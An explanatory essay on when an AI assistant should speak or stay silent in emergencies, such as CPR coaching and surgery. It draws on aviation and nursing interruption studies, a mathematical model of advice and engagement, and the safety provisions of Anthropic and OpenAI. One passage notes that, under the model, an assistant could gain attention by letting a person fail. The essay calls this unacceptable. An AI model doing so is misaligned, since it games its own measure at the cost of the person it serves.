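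Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, and guiding a caller through CPR is probably one of them. When a tested script exists, the assistant should follow it and use principles for whatever the script leaves out. In a suicidal crisis, no sentence is safe to reuse with everyone, so the assistant has to rely more on principles, though negotiators' transcripts can still provide examples.

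### What simulated users make cheap

A language model can simulate thousands of callers for an assistant to practice with, since real emergencies are too rare and too dangerous to provide all the practice it needs. AI can also label the right moments to speak. Umapathi paid about five cents per video for an AI agent to label them.

Simulation also lets researchers replay the same moment with different choices, whereas with a real person they would see what followed only one of them. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes a method that splits a message into chunks, simulates an interruption after each one, and labels the interruptions that both improve the result and use fewer resources. However, these conversations were between AI agents, which don't lose their place when interrupted the way a nurse does.

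Artificial conversations may also be too easy. Nama and colleagues told a language model to write chats with a clear trigger for each of the AI's messages, but real callers often give vague or misleading answers. The earpiece assistant spoke at about 15% of turns in artificial dialogues and 5.8% in the real interviews. Chen and colleagues see the lower rate as suitable restraint, since the interviewees were not expecting help. But they scored only the messages the assistant gave, so it may also have missed moments when help would have been useful.

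Labels can depend on information the assistant won't have. Umapathi also tried labels that a language model had written from descriptions of videos, without seeing the videos themselves. These were ten times cheaper and covered four times as many clips, but a model trained on them did worse on unfamiliar videos than one trained on recordings from an unrelated project. The descriptions mentioned things not visible in the frames, so the model learned to guess. A simulated emergency call could have the same flaw if the father has stopped breathing in the script but a real phone would pick up only shouting.

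Developers can also choose the wrong version of a model if they test it on the kind of data they trained it on. Adding labels from Umapathi's video agent lowered the model's score on familiar videos by 0.042 but raised it on unfamiliar ones by 0.021. The score on unfamiliar videos matters more for an assistant that will face emergencies its developers didn't anticipate.

Simulated callers differ most from real people in how they carry out instructions. A simulated caller can compress the chest by five centimetres as soon as the assistant says so, but every student in the Thai manikin experiment pressed too lightly. Simulation is good for rejecting an assistant that talks constantly or delays a warning past its deadline. Only tests with real people can show whether a frightened person hears the instructions, understands them and can follow them.

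## When should the assistant stay silent?

Even a well-trained assistant will sometimes misjudge when to speak, so some periods of silence are better set in advance. Airlines and hospitals have tried setting such periods for their own staff, with mixed results.

### The sterile cockpit

US airline crews have worked under the "sterile cockpit" rule since 1981. During critical phases of flight, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight crewmember duties* (1981) prohibits duties not needed to operate the aircraft safely and any activity that could distract the crew. These phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck* reports that the FAA introduced the rule after reviewing a series of accidents in which non-essential conversations and activities had distracted the crew.

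The rule lets pilots climbing through 5,000 feet discuss anything they need to fly safely, but they may not chat, eat or point out the sights to passengers. It also bars the airline from requiring crews to order galley supplies during the climb. A hospital could similarly prevent an assistant from mentioning billing codes during a resuscitation, whatever the supplier's default settings.

Surgeons have borrowed the idea, but an operation is harder to divide into phases than a flight. The American College of Surgeons (2016) points out that critical events can occur throughout an operation, whereas they are much more concentrated in a flight. It recommends structured communication for moments a team can predict, such as clipping a bulging artery in the brain.

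In surgery, distractions seem to come at the wrong times. *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks* cites a study of 30 procedures that recorded 17.4 distracting events an hour while patients were going under anaesthesia, 9 an hour during the operation and 30 an hour during recovery. *A Quantitative Analysis of Intraoperative Distractions and When They Occur* reports that scrubbed staff were disrupted most often while removing or joining sections of bowel, when they had critical decisions to make.

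Wadhera, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *Is the "sterile cockpit" concept applicable to cardiovascular surgery*, looked for a stretch of heart surgery that could be kept quiet for everyone. They found none, because mental workload peaked at different times for different roles. So they chose eight critical events during heart-lung bypass and introduced set wording for staff to use with each other at each one.

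Communication breakdowns fell from 11.5 to 7.3 per operation, even though exchanges rose from 35.1 to 46.8. That is about one breakdown for every six exchanges, down from one for every three. The study compared 18 operations before the change with 16 after it, so other changes could have contributed. Still, the results suggest that a team may benefit more from agreed messages at agreed moments than from general quiet. An assistant in an operating room should also decide separately for each person whether to stay silent, since the surgeon may be overloaded while a colleague has time to listen.

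### Vests for nurses

Some hospitals ask nurses to wear a "do not interrupt" vest while giving medicines. *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested the vests in a randomized trial on eight wards of an Adelaide hospital. Four wards, chosen at random, used the vests together with staff and patient education, reminders and ways of diverting interruptions. Before the trial, nurses were interrupted 57 times per 100 doses, and 88% of these interruptions had nothing to do with the medication.

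Unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses on the wards where nurses wore vests. After adjustment, that was 15 fewer than on the control wards. Nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of survey respondents would have supported them as hospital policy.

The trial did not measure errors, but the earlier Sydney study associated each interruption with 12.7% more clinical errors. If interruptions cause that increase, 15 fewer interruptions per 100 doses would reduce clinical errors by only about 2%. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial in 29 French hospital units. That trial was designed to detect a 45% fall in errors, so it had no realistic chance of detecting such a small benefit. Nurses made errors in 7.1% of doses on units with vests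 and 6.2% on units without them, but the difference was not significant. There was also no clear change in interruptions.

Nurses there wore the vest for 90% of doses, so enforcement was not the problem. Compliance was only 4.8% in *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, a study of newborn intensive care. Broader programmes may do better. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes one that cut interruptions from 17.3 to 9.1 per medication round.

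Vests can also discourage urgent interruptions. The French posters told patients that they could still interrupt if they urgently needed a nurse, but Berdot and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients felt inhibited from raising urgent matters with nurses in vests. Unless the patient judges which matters are urgent, a vest discourages a report of chest pain as much as a question about lunch. Software can sort its own messages before anyone hears them, so it should be able to hold back most of the unrelated ones and still deliver the urgent ones.

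### What redundant advice costs

The sterile cockpit rule protects the task in progress. Silence can also keep people receptive to later warnings, because those who hear a lot of unnecessary advice may stop listening. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this effect. One of its examples is a driver whose car warns of a collision every time it enters its own garage.

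In the model, a person makes a series of decisions, some familiar and some unfamiliar. Their engagement, a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that they follow the assistant's advice. It changes after each decision:

- If the assistant gives advice and the person would have been right anyway, engagement falls by 30%.
- If the advice prevents a mistake, engagement rises by 30% of the distance to 1.
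- If the person makes a mistake, either without advice or after ignoring it, engagement rises by the same amount.
- If the assistant stays silent and the person is right, engagement does not change.

If someone starts with full engagement (1.0), one redundant tip lowers it to 0.7, which means there is a 30% chance that they will ignore the next tip. A second redundant tip lowers engagement to 0.49 and a third to 0.34. If the fourth tip prevents a mistake, engagement recovers only to 0.54.

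The assistant infers engagement from the person's decisions because it cannot observe it directly. It also predicts how the person would do with and without advice, and plans several steps ahead. Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions, alternating familiar and unfamiliar tasks in blocks of 20. The simulated person was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Selective advice led to 91% correct decisions, constant advice to 85% and no advice to 77%. The selective assistant stayed silent during familiar tasks, so the person was still engaged when the unfamiliar ones began.

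Selective advice usually did less well than it did in this run. When the tasks changed at random, the same settings gave 86.6% for selective advice, 83.6% for constant advice and 65.1% for none. Constant advice therefore added more than 18 points over silence, and being selective added another three. The best approach also depended on how well the person did alone. If they were right on 90% of familiar tasks, the assistant did best by staying silent on those tasks, but if they were right on 80%, it did best by always giving advice.

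Several assumptions limit the model's use to designers. The advice is always right, so there are no false alarms, and all mistakes are equally serious. The people are simulated and always know whether they would have been right without help. A mistake made while the assistant is silent also raises engagement, so in principle an assistant could gain attention by letting someone fail. That might be tolerable in a parking lesson but would be unacceptable in an assistant for emergencies.

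### When people can switch the advice off

*Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) then studied real people. Participants made decisions of varying difficulty while an AI gave unprompted advice on either every decision or only some. They could switch the advice off and back on at any time.

Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to switch the assistant off, and they were slow to switch it back on even when its advice would clearly have helped. The conference abstract includes no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, and the participants were not in an emergency. But the finding suggests that Steyvers and Mayer's simulated people are too forgiving, because they start to listen again after a single mistake. A real person who has switched the assistant off does not hear its next warning.

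### Five reasons for silence

A message is worth an interruption only if *p·B* is greater than *c*, so the reasons for silence fall into three groups: the person may not need the message, the message may not help, or the interruption may be too disruptive.

An assistant should usually say nothing if the person is already doing the right thing, but it has to judge whether they would keep going without its help. An experienced paramedic will continue chest compressions without encouragement. A beginner may be pressing correctly only because a voice is counting, as seems to have been true of the students who stopped when their dispatcher paused. The assistant should therefore keep counting for a beginner.

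The assistant should also stay silent when it can't name anything the listener would do differently after hearing a message. It can put the message in a log or on a screen instead. For example, telling a surgeon that blood pressure has fallen is pointless when the anaesthetist has just announced it and started a transfusion. Continuing to do something counts as an action, so "Help is on its way" is worth saying if it keeps a tired rescuer going. This test does not suit emotional crises, where a person may need a reply that shows someone has understood, even if there is nothing to do yet.

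The assistant should stay silent while a dispatcher or team leader is giving instructions, because a second voice may contradict the first. This reason is weaker if the assistant knows something that the dispatcher or leader does not. For example, if it can see that the patient's chest is not moving, it should tell the dispatcher.

Uncertainty is a good reason to withhold a command but a weaker reason to withhold a question. "Is he breathing?" takes less than a second to say, and the answer may resolve the uncertainty. The assistant also needs less confidence when the stakes are higher, and a slim chance of a death can justify a single message. But a family would soon switch off an assistant that spoke up at every noise in the house, so *c* has to include the harm of losing their attention.

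Finally, a person may be unable to take in anything more, as when a surgeon is clamping a torn artery. The message may still be correct, useful and needed, so the assistant should hold it and set a deadline for delivering it, much as aircraft delay some warnings during take-off. If one of the first three reasons applies, the assistant can usually drop the message altogether.

### The case against silence

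Following any of these reasons for silence can leave someone to die without a warning. Suppose an assistant often hears sounds that have a 2% chance of being a child choking, but speaks only when the chance is at least 5%. Over 1,000 such sounds, it would stay silent while about 20 children choked. Asking "Is everyone all right?" each time would mean about 980 unnecessary questions, but most parents would probably accept hearing one a month.

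Developers may underrate the harm of staying silent because it is harder to see than the harm of false alarms. A family annoyed by false alarms complains or turns the assistant off, and the company can count both. A death that a warning might have prevented may never be traced to the assistant's silence, particularly if the assistant kept no record of having considered a warning. An assistant should therefore log its serious decisions to stay silent, with the reasons, so that clinicians can review them.

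Silence can also mislead. Users who rely on a detector relax when it is quiet. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped while the stall was getting worse. A daughter who knows her phone is listening may take its silence as a sign that her father is only asleep. An assistant should therefore make clear why it is silent. A professional's display could show that the assistant is still monitoring and how many messages it is holding. When a dispatcher takes over, the assistant could tell the caller, "Follow the dispatcher now," and then stop speaking.

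An assistant can also help without interrupting. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small AI model to detect conversations about suicide or self-harm and show a banner with ways to reach human support, and the user can keep typing. This suits someone already looking at the screen, but quiet messages, like the side-panel alerts about suicide risk, are easy to miss.

The argument from duty does not depend on how often warnings succeed. A bystander who sees a stranger about to step in front of a bus should shout, even if the stranger finds it rude. An assistant that a user installed to watch over them has a stronger reason to speak than a passer-by, because the user may have taken fewer precautions as a result. This duty does not justify comments on anything less than serious danger.

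### What developers require in emergencies

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) allows operators, the companies that build products on Claude, to restrict Claude's default behaviour, but it gives users some protections that "operators cannot override". According to *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, the constitution requires Claude to point users to emergency services or "provide basic safety information" whenever someone's life is at risk, even if it can say nothing more.

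That last condition makes most sense if an operator has limited what Claude can discuss, so the emergency rule is probably one of the protections that operators can't remove. A company could stop a cooking assistant from giving medical advice, but should not be able to stop it from telling a user with a badly burned child to call an ambulance.

A user's request for silence is harder to handle. Anthropic wants Claude to be more wary of instructions to unlock a behavior than of instructions to be more cautious. "Don't interrupt me" can look like an instruction to be cautious, but in an emergency it removes a protection. When someone mutes it, an assistant could say that it will still speak if a life seems to be in danger.

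The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, more directly addressed an assistant that watches through a camera. OpenAI (2025) instructed its models to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm", a root-level rule that neither developers nor users can override. If a model saw something on live video that could cause imminent injury or death, it was to interject. In unclear cases, it was to wait for stronger evidence.

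In an example from OpenAI, a cook walks away from a lit stove, and the model should stay silent until dark smoke rises from the pan. Waiting reduces false alarms but delays the warning. That is reasonable for a pan but would be less so for a toddler near a pool, where the first clear sign of danger may come too late.

The wording in these examples is weaker than the timing. A user working under unstable scaffolding gets a warning that it looks unsteady, followed by "Please be careful." The warning is nine words long and doesn't tell the user to move. OpenAI also wanted the model to acknowledge its lack of training and avoid prescribing a solution. Such hedging may protect people from bad advice when they have time to check it, but callers asked to do CPR agreed least often when the request was phrased in a similarly tentative way.

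The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes it as organised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers and users can still direct the models only within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the order of authority essentially unchanged from an earlier version, but criticised OpenAI for putting less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what root-level rules are for. The duty to interject has therefore probably survived, although the wording quoted here is from 2025.

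The October 2025 version divided its rules for people in emotional crisis between two levels. At root level, it required the assistant to advise someone in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The instruction to be supportive and never quit the conversation was at user level, which Mowshowitz notes users can still explicitly override. A user could therefore ask the assistant to respond differently, but could not cancel the advice to get help.

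None of these rules can help a user who has closed the app. If an assistant speaks unnecessarily on calm days, the user may have turned it off by the time it should speak.

### Two hard moments

In the first case, a surgeon is trying to stop a sudden bleed, and the assistant has noticed that the painkiller planned for that evening may be slightly too strong for the patient's kidneys. In the second, the daughter is giving her father chest compressions at 80 a minute, well below the recommended 100–120.

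| Reason for silence | Surgeon | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Already doing the right thing | Yes | No, she is too slow |
| The message changes no action | Not until the bleeding stops | No, she can speed up now |
| Another person is guiding | Not on this question | Only if a dispatcher is on the line |
| The assistant is too unsure | Partly | No, it can count her compressions |
| No room for more input | Yes | There is room for a word or a number |

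The assistant should not raise a minor query with the surgeon until the bleeding is under control. It can keep the query on a list until then, but must raise it before the patient leaves the operating room. The question does not need the surgeon, so the assistant can ask the anaesthetist sooner if they have time. It must also keep checking that the query is still minor. If it finds that the bleeding patient is still receiving heparin, a blood thinner, it should immediately say "Stop the heparin" to whoever controls the drip, so that the surgeon can keep working.

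The assistant should speak in the daughter's case. Ten compressions at her pace take 7.5 seconds, which is long enough to measure the rate. If an ambulance took eight minutes, she would give her father 240 fewer compressions than at 110 a minute. Telling her "You're going too slowly" would blame her without giving her a pace to follow, so the assistant should start counting aloud at the right speed. Under Steyvers and Mayer's model, every further number would be redundant advice once she catches up. Treating the count that way would be a mistake with an untrained rescuer, so the assistant should keep counting.

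If a dispatcher is already coaching her, the assistant should send the measured rate to the emergency centre, provided the centre's system can receive it. If it can't, the assistant should say "Faster" once, in a gap between the dispatcher's sentences, because a dispatcher who can't see her may not know she is too slow.
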